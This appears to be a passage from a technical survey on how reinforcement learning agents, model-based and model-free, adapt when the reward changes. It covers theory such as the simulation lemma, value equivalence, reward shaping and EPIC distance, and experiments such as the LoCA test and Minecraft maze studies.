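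Suppose the model of the five cells wrongly predicts that each move fails 5% of the time and leaves the agent where it is. $\epsilon_P$ is 0.1, and since the agent can collect the reward only once, $V_{\max}$ is 1. The bound is 0.45, but the actual error for "left" is only 0.009, because the model gives "left" a value of 0.891 instead of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99 the bound rises to 4.95, which is useless when no value exceeds 1. If an agent can earn reward at every step, $V_{\max}$ also grows with the horizon, so the bound grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) replaces the formula with the tightest one possible and confirms that the original is loose for long horizons and large model errors. Even so, small errors can add up over the hundreds of steps in a Minecraft task.

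Accuracy in every state is the harder condition to meet, because an agent usually has good data only where its old policy went. The survey gives another version of the lemma for this case. Its bound has one term for the model's average error on the data and another for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Moving the reward to the opposite end of the world makes the second term large.

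In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much exploration would prepare an agent for any reward. Their agent first acts for a number of episodes without reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one an adversary chose to be difficult, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records without acting again.

To prepare, the agent gives itself a practice reward of 1 for being in a particular state at a particular time step, and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that go there. It repeats this for every state and time step. The agent then runs these policies in random order and estimates the dynamics by counting the transitions it records. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect any policy's total reward.

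With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a permitted loss of $\epsilon$, this takes on the order of $H^5 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. Afterwards the agent can plan for any number of rewards. Jin and colleagues also proved that every method needs at least on the order of $H^2 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. Learning to act well for a single reward known from the start takes about $H^2 S A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, so preparing for every reward can take up to $S$ times as many, which means up to five times as many in the five cells and up to a million times as many in a world with a million states.

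Few experiments need an agent that is prepared for every possible reward. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), if the agent has to prepare for only $N$ fixed rewards, the number of episodes grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$, and only with the logarithm of $N$. Preparing for both ends of the causeway therefore takes far fewer episodes than preparing for every possible reward, but an agent trained only on gold has done neither.

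### A model that suits only the old reward

Some model-based agents do not even aim for accuracy everywhere. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited memory should model only what its planning requires. Planning uses a model to compute updates of the form

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

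where $v$ is some estimate of value, the policy $\pi$ picks the action $A$, and the dynamics produce the next state $S'$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same result for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. For planning with those policies and functions, it makes no difference which model the agent has.

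If $\Pi$ contains only the go-right policy, a model of the five cells can be wrong about every move to the left. These errors can matter a lot after a change of reward. For example, the model might predict that "left" leaves the agent where it is. If the experimenter then announces that cell 1 gives a reward, a planner using this model finds no way to get there.

Adding every other policy to $\Pi$ corrects that error but may leave another. Under the old reward, stepping into cell 1 ends the episode with nothing earned. A model can store this as "episode over" without recording which cell the agent entered, and still give correct values for every policy under the old reward. The model then has no representation of cell 1 to which the announcement could apply.

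Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies to the set $\Pi$ or functions to the set $\mathcal{V}$ can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. In a finite world with a known reward, only the true dynamics remain once $\Pi$ has as many independent policies as there are actions and $\mathcal{V}$ has as many independent functions as there are states. Training on varied rewards supplies more functions, so it should bring a model closer to the true dynamics than training on one reward, which may leave it far from them.

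Grimm and colleagues restricted the capacity of models for small navigation and control tasks, and found that models built for value equivalence produced better policies than models built to predict the next state. However, they tested each model on the task it was built for, which is where a value-equivalent model should perform best. They also interpret MuZero, DeepMind's agent for board games and Atari, as an approximate case of value equivalence. MuZero plans with a learned model, but that alone is no reason to expect it to adapt quickly to a new reward. Researchers built the LoCA test partly to find out which agents really replan after a local change.

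### Telling the agent, or letting it find out

In the cases so far, the agent knows the new reward. If it has to discover the change itself, how it explores can matter more than its model.

Suppose the reward on the lava causeway moves from the gold to the iron and nobody tells the agent. A planner that learns rewards from experience walks to the gold, earns 0 and corrects its record. Every step it knows about now earns 0, including a step into the lava, because falling in never had a penalty beyond losing the chance of gold. All its plans therefore have equal value. If it breaks ties at random among the four moves, it will reach the iron in one episode out of 2,702 on average. An agent that only avoids the lava and chooses at random between east and west will reach it in one episode out of two.

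The Q-learner's outdated values still rank walking along the causeway above stepping off it, so it may find the iron sooner than the planner. Someone who saw only the learning curves would conclude that the world model had slowed the planner down, when the cause was how the planner explored. A planner that treated its old record of the iron as doubtful would walk straight there in six steps to check, and it would need its model to do so.

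Jin and colleagues do not regard learning the reward as the main difficulty, because an agent that visits every important state often enough also collects enough data to learn the reward. But few agents in reward-change experiments explore that thoroughly. An experimenter who withholds the new reward can at least separate the two causes of delay by counting the episodes before the agent first touches the iron and the episodes it needs after that.

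If the experimenter tells a planner the new reward rule, the Q-learner it is compared with needs the rule too. Otherwise the two agents differ in what they know as well as in how they learn. The Q-learner cannot use the rule directly, but it can apply it to a log of past steps. It replaces the reward on each logged step with the reward under the new rule, then repeats its updates on the corrected log. If the log contains one step from cell 2 into cell 1 and one from cell 3 into cell 2, the values for going left become correct without further practice.

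### Reward changes that require no new behaviour

An experimenter can change every number in the reward function and still leave the agent with nothing new to do. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant has this effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious case, called potential-based shaping. The experimenter assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and adds to every reward the term

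$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state and the discounted potential of the final state. If final states have a potential of 0, every policy's total discounted reward from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

In the five cells, with the reward still at the right end, let the potential be 2 in cell 2, 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. A step left from cell 3 now earns 0.8 and a step right earns $-1$, but going right is still better over two steps. Two steps right earn $-1 + 0.9 \times 1 = -0.1$ in total, and two steps left earn $0.8 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -1$. The totals used to be 0.9 and 0, so both have fallen by 1, the potential of cell 3, and an agent that ignored the change would still behave optimally.

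A Q-learner may nevertheless get worse for a while. With a learning rate of 1, its first step right lowers the value of that action from 0.9 to −0.1, while the value of "left" stays at 0.73, so it goes left in the next episode. This dip shows only that its stored Q-values are no longer consistent with each other. Shaping can also speed up learning, which is why designers use it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts from suitably different Q-values.

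Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the dynamics and original reward. An experimenter who adds a bonus for approaching the diamond, without writing it as a difference in potential, may therefore have changed the task.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turned this into a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Their EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in positive scale and shaping. The calculation first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

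$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random states. The experimenter chooses the distributions behind these averages. The next step is to find the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

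$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exact opposites, with 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. If every combination of cells and actions has equal weight, the rewards for the two ends of the five-cell row have a correlation of −0.25 and a distance of 0.79. That is only slightly more than for uncorrelated rewards, even though the best policies go in opposite directions. Both rewards are 0 almost everywhere, and EPIC does not account for the dynamics, so the distance does not reflect that the agent has to choose between the ends.

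A small EPIC distance is more informative than a large one. Gleave and colleagues proved that the loss from following the best policy for the wrong reward is at most a constant times the EPIC distance, as long as the chosen transitions cover those that the two best policies produce. A large distance need not mean any loss. If actions have no effect on the world, for example, every policy earns the same, however much the rewards differ. *STARC* (2023) criticizes the guarantee because EPIC does not bound the loss relative to the total reward available, which it argues is what matters.

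For a switch between two tasks in a small world, a more direct check is to score the old policy under the new reward. In the five-cell example, the old policy scores 0 out of a possible 0.9 when the reward moves to cell 1, so the agent has to gain the full 0.9 through new learning. In the shaping example, the old policy still gets the best possible score.

### Does fast adaptation imply a world model?

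Agents can adapt quickly without a separate world model. Any one of three things is enough for this, namely a stored set of successor features, a corrected log of past steps, or a policy that takes the current goal as an input and was trained on both goals. But each of these contains information about the dynamics in some form. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

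Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, made that idea precise. They consider agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal may be to reach some state, to pass through several in order, or to achieve either of two such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, its dynamics never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
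- The agent sees the full state and always takes the same action in the same situation.
- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can then reconstruct the probability $P$ of any transition, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

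If a step east succeeds with probability 0.95 and the agent achieves goals of depth 101 at 90% of the best possible rate, the estimate of that probability is within about 0.03 of the true value. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent must try the step east 20 times. With its first action, it commits to succeeding either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. As $k$ rises from 0 to 20, its choice switches from "more than" to "at most". The switching point, here around 19, reveals the probability of success without any need to look inside the agent.

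Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot avoid learning a model, because training it to pursue many long goals teaches it the dynamics whether or not its designer included a model. They tested the reconstruction in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, violating the theorem's last assumption, but the reconstruction's average error still fell with goal depth roughly as the theorem predicts. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), a model-free agent learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm to just four target positions. A model extracted from its Q-values was accurate enough to train a nearly optimal policy on all three test tasks.

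But the theorem does not apply to a typical reward-change experiment. An agent that has learned only to walk to the gold pursues one goal, and its policy may contain no information about the western tiles. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals even if its policy reveals nothing about the dynamics. The causeway also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because the agent cannot return from the lava or from either metal block within an episode.

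Where the theorem applies, it shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. The information could be spread across the agent's responses to thousands of familiar goals, and the agent might still have no way to apply it to an unfamiliar reward. The agent might also use its knowledge skilfully to pursue a goal its designer never intended, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

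Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions, so the theorem also covers agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of the state, as a player in Minecraft does. For agents that choose partly at random, $\delta$ must be below one half, and the reconstruction is less accurate. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is not competent at every goal, one can construct a model that fits the agent's behaviour but differs from the true dynamics in at least one transition. Good performance on some goals therefore does not establish that an agent's knowledge of the rest of the world is correct.

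A change of reward also leaves some knowledge untested. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt (2024), which shows that agents that adapt to changes in the world itself must know which variables cause which. An agent that only switches goals in an unchanging world doesn't need this knowledge, because it only has to predict which values the variables will take together.

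## Experiments in small worlds built to isolate a change of reward

A planner with a perfect model of five cells adapts easily to a new reward, but adapting is harder for agents that have to learn their models. The early pendulum experiment in Atkeson and Santamaría's *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (1997) matched the theory's prediction, and recent work has found similar recoveries. In simulations for *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), performance fell for all but one type of agent after the reward changed, and all the model-based agents then recovered.

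A model-based learner that recovers quickly may be reusing its old model, or it may just learn any new task quickly. To tell these apart, an experiment must include a situation where learning quickly doesn't help.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) built such a situation and called it Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. They took the idea from neuroscience, where experimenters design tasks to tell habitual choices from deliberate ones in people and rodents.

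The test has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends of a world, and reaching either one ends the episode. On the lava causeway, T1 could be the gold block and T2 the iron block. Training runs in three phases.

1. Gold pays 4 and iron pays 2. The agent starts from places all over the causeway and trains until its policy, values and model have stopped changing. From most tiles, the best plan is to walk to the gold.
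2. Gold now pays 1, and nobody tells the agent. Every episode starts at the gold end, beyond a one-way passage, so the agent sees nothing but the area around the gold whatever it does.
3. Gold still pays 1, but the agent again starts from places that let it explore the whole causeway. The experimenter checks which way it walks.

In phase 2 the agent learns one new fact, that gold gives a reward of 1. It already knows from phase 1 that iron gives 2 and how to reach it. An agent that plans with an accurate model can combine these facts and walk west from its first step in phase 3. A model-free agent has corrected its values only near the gold, and its values for the rest of the causeway still favour going east. More training in phase 2 will not help, because the agent doesn't visit the tiles where its policy is wrong during that phase.

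This design also avoids the exploration problem from the previous section, because the agent has already received reward from both blocks and has nothing to search for. Phase 2 changes the starting positions as well as the reward, but the dynamics and the endings stay the same. An experimenter could build the passage in Malmo with a two-block drop, which a Minecraft player cannot jump back up.

Van Seijen and colleagues first used a grid of 25 by 4 cells, in which changing a single reward changes the best policy almost everywhere. The discount factor is 0.97, so a reward loses half its value after about 23 steps. Before the change, T1 gives twice the reward of T2, so it is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps further away. After the change, T2 gives twice the reward of T1 and is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps further away.

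To score an agent, the experimenter stops its learning at regular intervals in phase 3, starts it roughly midway between the goals, and records the fraction $f_i$ of episodes in which it reaches T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret adds up the failures:

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_{i} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between checks. If the checks are 1,000 steps apart and the agent fails the first three completely and passes the rest, its regret is 3,000. An agent that heads for T2 from the start has a regret of 0.

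The table gives results for the grid, in thousands of steps. The middle column is for agents that learned the second task without the first two phases. Sarsa is a model-free method like Q-learning, except that it updates its values from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |
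| Planner that recomputes all its values at every step | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same planner, learning its model at a tenth of the rate | 78.8 | 0 |
| The same planner, with irrelevant information that multiplies the states by five | 33.0 | 0 |
| Agent with the same kind of model that updates one value per step | 10.3 | 1.7 |

When trained from scratch, Sarsa and the planner with irrelevant information perform about equally well, and the slow planner performs worst. Only the three planners get a LoCA score of 0, which separates them from the model-free agents. But Sarsa and Q-learning also did better after the first two phases than from scratch, so an experimenter who saw only that improvement could easily have concluded that they use a model.

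Agents that have a model can also adapt poorly to a change of reward. Van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead. A prediction several steps ahead depends on what the agent does in between, and these models' predictions were based on its usual policy. When learning from scratch, the five-step model had the lowest regret, at 34,500 steps against 43,000 for the one-step model. In the LoCA test, its regret was 34,800 steps against 1,700 for the one-step model. Successor features have the same weakness.

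### MuZero and the car on the hill

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, which had set records on Atari games. They used Mountain Car, a classic control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom of the valley, where the car had to be almost at rest. For the one-way passage, they made every action near the top push the car towards T1.

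MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240 steps, against 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero was no faster than Sarsa when learning from scratch (15,210 steps against 12,550), so it carried over something useful from the earlier phases. But the planners on the grid had a regret of 0, and Mountain Car is a simple problem for an agent that can master Atari games. Increasing MuZero's simulations per move from 50 to 100 made no substantial difference.

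Two years later, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) proposed a partial explanation for MuZero's poor result. MuZero searches only a limited number of steps ahead and relies on a learned value function beyond that. It computes the training targets for this function when it visits each state, then saves them in a replay buffer, a store of past experience. In phase 2 the car visits only the area around T1. The saved targets for the rest of the valley still date from when T1 gave a reward of 4, so the value function keeps leading the car toward T1. Wan and colleagues did not run an experiment on MuZero to confirm this. If they are right, MuZero could have driven the wrong way even with an accurate model.

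PlaNet, another model-based agent, got no score because it could not solve Mountain Car even before the reward changed. The car needs 80 to 120 steps to reach a goal, far more than PlaNet had needed to solve earlier tasks with rare rewards, such as one that took 10 to 15.

### A pass mark instead of a score

Wan and colleagues doubted that the LoCA regret measures how far an agent falls short of ideal planning. In phase 3 the agent can see the whole world again, and almost any reinforcement learning agent will improve. How fast it improves depends on its exploration and how it represents what it sees, as well as its model.

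The revised test is pass or fail. It compares the agent's average return throughout training, usually measured from starting points all over the world, with the best possible return. The agent passes if it comes close to the best in phase 1 and again in phase 2, while it is still confined to the area around T1. If it falls short in phase 1, the result is inconclusive. This is a cleaner test of whether an agent can replan, but it reveals little about speed, since an agent may take a very long time in phase 2 and still pass.

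Small differences in design determined which agents passed. Wan and colleagues tested three simple model-based agents on a version of the grid in which a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three learned the first task about equally fast. The agent that passed used its model to update the values of states picked at random from the whole grid. The other two failed. One had the same model but updated only the value of its current state, which was always near T1 in phase 2. The other updated random states but used a model that predicted two steps ahead.

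In phase 2 the two failed agents earned less than Sarsa, which has no model. Sarsa kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. The other two no longer preferred T1 but had not learned to prefer T2, so they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Ranking the agents by their return in phase 2 would therefore place Sarsa above the other two, even though their policies had at least begun to respond to the change in reward.

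### PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the replay buffer

The same paper tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn from images. PlaNet makes a new plan before each action, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience. The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm onto one of two targets in opposite corners and keep it there. The agents saw the arm from above in 64-by-64-pixel images. Phase 2 lasted 250,000 steps for PlaNet and 500,000 for DreamerV2.

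Both agents learned the first task but failed to adapt in phase 2. Maps of the rewards that DreamerV2 predicted at each position show why, and PlaNet's maps look similar.

In one version of the experiment, the agents kept their replay buffers when the reward changed. The buffer was large enough to hold all their experience, so old records in which T1 gave a reward of 4 stayed mixed with new ones in which it gave 1. The model learned from both and continued to overestimate T1. The agents performed poorly even in phase 3, when the whole world was open again, and DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target even in a much longer run.

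In the other version, Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement under the new conditions. The model then predicted the reward at T1 correctly, which the large buffer had prevented, but its predictions were wrong everywhere else, including at T2, where the reward had not changed. It had no training data from outside the T1 area, and training a neural network on one region can overwrite what it has learned about others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

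These maps show errors in predicting reward, not in predicting how the arm moves. The two are easy to confuse because the Dreamer literature uses "world model" to cover both. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that Dreamer's world model includes networks that predict images, rewards and the end of the episode, which train together with the part that predicts the dynamics. Giving the agent the new reward rule would bypass the faulty reward predictor, and PlaNet might then have gone straight to T2. It might also have failed, because long training in one corner could have damaged its knowledge of the dynamics elsewhere. The reward maps do not show whether such damage occurred.

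Wan and colleagues did get one agent to pass the test. They started from a simple linear version of Dyna, an older design that learns a model and uses it to make extra updates to a value function. This version describes each state by a set of overlapping tiles. An update for one state affects only the few others that share a tile with it, so the agent can correct T1 without disturbing T2.

The original linear Dyna still failed on Mountain Car because it planned from artificial states that the car could never encounter. Wan and colleagues made it plan from states the car had visited. The modified agent came close to the best possible return in phase 2, even when half of the car's actions had random effects. It needed a large store of visited states, because in a small one the states around T1 soon displaced the others. The stored states remain valid when the reward changes, so they do not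 have the replay buffer's problem.

Replacing the tiles with neural networks brought the difficulty back. The best setting used a large buffer and sampled rewarded steps more often than others, but it still produced an inferior policy. With longer training in phase 2, the model eventually forgot the reward at T2 completely.

### Forgetting only what has changed

Later work showed that these failures, found in agents from 2018 to 2020, are not inherent to neural world models. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) changed only which records the agent discards from its replay buffer. Instead of discarding the oldest records first, wherever they came from, the new buffer discards old records from near what the agent has just seen. As the agent explores the area around T1, the outdated rewards of 4 disappear from the buffer while the rewards of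 2 at the other end remain. PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna all adapted with this buffer.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) splits the model as well as the data. The agent first moves at random, then groups the states it has seen by how much reward they give. Each group gets its own model and buffer. The agent also trains a classifier to detect rewards that do not fit any group. When such a reward appears, the agent identifies which group the state belongs to, clears that group's buffer and retrains only that group's model.

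Keeping three complete models took three times the memory and computing time of an ordinary agent. A lighter version shares one network, separates only the final layers that predict reward, and keeps a list of which records belong to which group. It used about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Alver and colleagues tested both versions with Dyna on Mountain Car and a small maze, and the lighter one with PlaNet and Dreamer on the robot arm. All of them passed and adapted much faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer, while the ordinary agents failed again.

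The method suits the test well. LoCA has three levels of reward (T1, T2 and everywhere else), and the agents settled on three groups in every run. Grouping states by reward would be harder in a game where dozens of events give different rewards, or where the same place can give rewards for different things at different times. The classifier also relies on the new reward differing from the old ones. If the reward at T1 had dropped from 4 to 2, the value T2 already had, the change might have been harder to detect.

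Alver and colleagues added two harder variants. One made all the rewards noisy. The other also made the area around T1 slippery in phase 2, with a slip probability of 0.2, so that the dynamics changed together with the reward. Both variants produced a similar pattern of results.

Success in the slippery variant is weak evidence that the method handles new dynamics, because the task hardly requires it to. The agent cannot leave the area around T1 once it is inside, and from anywhere else the best plan is to go to T2, whether or not the ground near T1 is slippery. The version that uses less computation could not have learned about the slipping, because after detecting a change it freezes every part of the model except one predictor of reward. An ice patch on the way to T2 would have been a much harder test, because the agent would have needed to change its route.

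### Learning the dynamics before the reward

An experimenter can also keep the dynamics and the reward separate from the start, instead of repairing a model after the change. In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) first trained a set of networks on the dynamics, using 100,000 samples of random movement and no reward. These networks compressed each state into a code, reconstructed the state from the code, predicted the next code given an action, and inferred the action taken between two successive codes. Zhang and colleagues then froze the part that produces the codes and trained a policy and value function on its output.

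The experiment reversed the sign of the reward, so simulated creatures that had earned reward for moving forward now had to make the original score as negative as possible. Only the policy and value function were retrained. The baseline was A3C, a model-free method, which either continued from its earlier training or started afresh with the same number of samples.

| Creature and task | Separate dynamics | A3C, continued | A3C, from scratch |
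|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, original reward (higher is better) | 68 | – | 55.4 |
| Swimmer, reversed reward (lower is better) | −86.3 | 0.6 | −4.6 |
| Ant, original reward (higher is better) | 508 | – | 24.3 |
| Ant, reversed reward (lower is better) | −908 | −11.8 | 2.2 |

The gaps between the two methods after the reversal are enormous, but the original-task scores in the row above explain most of the gap for the four-legged Ant. A3C scored 24.3 on that task against 508 for the agent with separate dynamics, so it was failing before the reward changed. The Swimmer gives better evidence because the two methods' original scores were fairly close.

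The original reward subtracts a penalty for effort so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the reversed task involves more than moving backwards. A creature can lower its score by walking backwards or by wasting energy, and how much each contributed to the −908 cannot be determined from the scores.

The agent carried over mainly its code for states. Zhang and colleagues stress that their method is "not a model-based one", since the creatures' policies learned from real steps and did no planning. When they removed the network that predicts the next code, the Ant's score on the original task fell from 508 to 281. Removing the network that identifies the action hurt more, leaving a score of 80.5. Knowing which features of a state the agent can influence seems to have mattered at least as much as predicting what comes next.

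A second experiment did use planning. The agent moved through a 10 by 10 grid with fixed walls, losing 0.1 per step and receiving 10 at the goal. After it had learned the dynamics from random movement, the goal was moved to new positions, in one case to a room where it had never been during practice. An agent that looked three steps ahead in its model learned both tasks much faster than A3C. It kept an advantage even when some of its moves went in random directions, although it had learned its model in a maze where every move worked. However, reaching the goal ended the episode, so moving the goal changed where episodes ended as well as the reward, the same complication described earlier for Malmo's quit handlers.

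### Why separate training succeeded where LoCA agents failed

The good results from Zhang and colleagues are compatible with the bad ones from LoCA because the agents faced very different problems. In the reversed-reward experiment, the researchers knew that only the reward had changed. They froze the code for states so that training could not overwrite it, and they trained the policy and value function from scratch so that neither kept anything learned from the old rewards. The agent could then practise the new task freely. In LoCA, PlaNet and DreamerV2 had to detect the change, learn about it from experience in one part of the world, and retain everything else they had learned.

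Zhang's agent would probably have failed LoCA as well. If its policy and value function had to start again in phase 2, they would learn only from the area around T1, and neither would represent the reward at T2. Frozen dynamics would not be enough to solve this, because the agent would also need a lasting record of where it had found reward and a way to plan with it.

The two designs therefore suit different claims about a Malmo agent. To test whether earlier learning reduces the practice an agent needs, the experimenter can switch the reward from gold to diamond, let the agent explore, and count its steps. To test whether the agent replans, the experimenter needs a design closer to LoCA, in which the agent can't practise on the tiles where its old policy is wrong. The gold-to-diamond switch can also test replanning if the experimenter tells the agent the new reward and scores its first episode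 before it learns anything more.

Either way, the result depends on the experience the model learns from. For three of their four creatures, Zhang and colleagues got much better scores when the dynamics networks learned from random movement beforehand than when they learned alongside the policy. The Ant scored 508 when the networks learned beforehand and 54 when they learned alongside the policy. The researchers attribute this to the instability of training both parts at once, but another advantage of random movement is that it favours no particular reward. Moving at random is enough for a simulated creature to try out most of its joints, or for an agent in a small maze to reach most of the walls. In Minecraft, it would leave much of the world unexplored.

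## Experiments in Minecraft where the goal or the task changes

Experiments on transfer in Minecraft usually change the layout of the world along with the reward, which makes it hard to tell what the agent had to relearn. One Malmo study comes close to changing only the reward, by moving the goal within a maze whose corridors stay the same.

### A goal that moves around a fixed maze

Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, built a maze in the shape of a double T. A corridor leads to a junction, and each branch leads to a second junction, so the maze has four ends. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent does not see the full state. Here it sees a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels from its own viewpoint, and it can turn left, turn right or go forward. Reaching the goal, which is at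 one of the four ends, gives a positive reward. Running into a wall gives a negative reward and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0.

A trial lasts 50 episodes, and the goal moves twice, at random points and without warning. The agent has to find the goal, keep returning to it, notice when it has moved and search again. Even a perfect searcher will sometimes fail if it can see the goal only from the goal's own corridor and the goal always moves to a different end. An agent that tries the ends one after another misses 1.5 times on average before its first success. After each move, it misses once at the old end and, on average, once more among the other three. That makes an average of 5.5 misses in 50 episodes, so the agent reaches the goal in 89% of them.

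The agent has two networks. An autoencoder, which learns to compress a picture and reconstruct it, turns each view into a short code, and a small control network turns the code into an action. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues evolved the control network. They scored 800 controllers by total reward, bred new ones from the better scorers, and repeated this for 400 generations. Evolution set the connections between neurons and also the rule by which the connections change while the agent acts:

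$$\Delta w_{ij} = m_j\,\alpha\,(A\,a_i a_j + B\,a_i + C\,a_j + D)$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the two connected neurons, and $\alpha$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are constants that evolution sets. The factor $m_j$ is a signal from a special type of neuron that switches learning on and off. When $m_j$ is 0, the connection's strength does not change. Changes in connection strength, together with loops in the network, let an agent remember from one episode to the next which end held the goal.

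The evolved agents reached a high average reward in the Malmo maze, which Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues describe as optimal performance. They ran no other method there, so the result does not show that these agents adapt faster than others would. They compared methods in an abstract version of the maze, with small grey images in place of Minecraft. When every method received only the images, the evolved agents beat three meta-learning methods, which train on many tasks to adapt quickly to the next. The missing inputs explain at least part of this gap, because one of the three, RL², also performed optimally once it received its usual extra inputs (the reward, its previous action and a signal that an episode had ended).

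The evolved agents do not receive the reward either. Evolution uses it to select controllers, but the agents see only the pictures. A teal block marks the goal in the Malmo maze, and a bright square marks it in the abstract version. Some of the evolved controllers had neurons that responded in opposite ways to the presence and absence of the bright square.

Whether this is a reward-only change depends on how one describes the reward. If the reward is for reaching a certain position, the reward function changes, but so does the appearance of the maze, because the teal block moves too. If the reward is for reaching the teal block, moving the block changes only the starting conditions. The lava causeway avoids this ambiguity because both metal blocks stay in place and only their rewards change. An experimenter could do the same in the double T by putting a block of a different colour at each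 end, changing which colour gives the reward, and passing the reward to the agent.

The agents also had a great deal of practice with moving goals. Evolution scored each controller on eight trials, so 800 controllers over 400 generations would come to 128 million episodes, with the goal moving among the same four ends throughout. Fast adaptation within a trial therefore shows that the agents can handle a familiar kind of change, but it is little evidence that they can handle a new kind. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues accept that model-based agents also adapt quickly, but object that someone has to build knowledge of the environment into them by hand. That objection was too strong even in 2020, since PlaNet had already learned its model from images. Ben-Iwhiwhu's controller does not predict the next view, so the experiment does not test whether a world model helps.

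### Recording the maze in advance

Live Minecraft is too slow for training on that scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Modulated Hebbian plus Q Network Architecture*, Ladosz, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2020), an overlapping team, used a Malmo maze of the same shape, where the agent takes 30 steps from the start to an end. At Malmo's normal speed, one copy of the game would take about six years to run 128 million episodes of that length. The team instead walked through the maze once, saved the picture at each state, and trained their agents on the saved pictures.

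This turns the game into a lookup table of recorded views. Weather, lag and leftover block changes can no longer interfere, so an experimenter could move the reward and be certain that nothing else had changed. But the method works only in a tiny world that the agent cannot alter, since an agent with a pickaxe would soon create views that nobody had recorded.

Ladosz and colleagues kept the reward in one place and tested whether an agent can learn a maze whose parts look alike. The corridor after the first junction looks the same whether the agent has turned left or right. This causes trouble for a deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network version of Q-learning, because it passes value back from the reward one step at a time, and this process breaks down when two different places produce the same picture.

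They added a second learner beside the DQN. It keeps a fading record, $E$, of which connections recently led from something the agent saw to something it did. Each connection then changes by

$$\Delta w = (r + b)\,E$$

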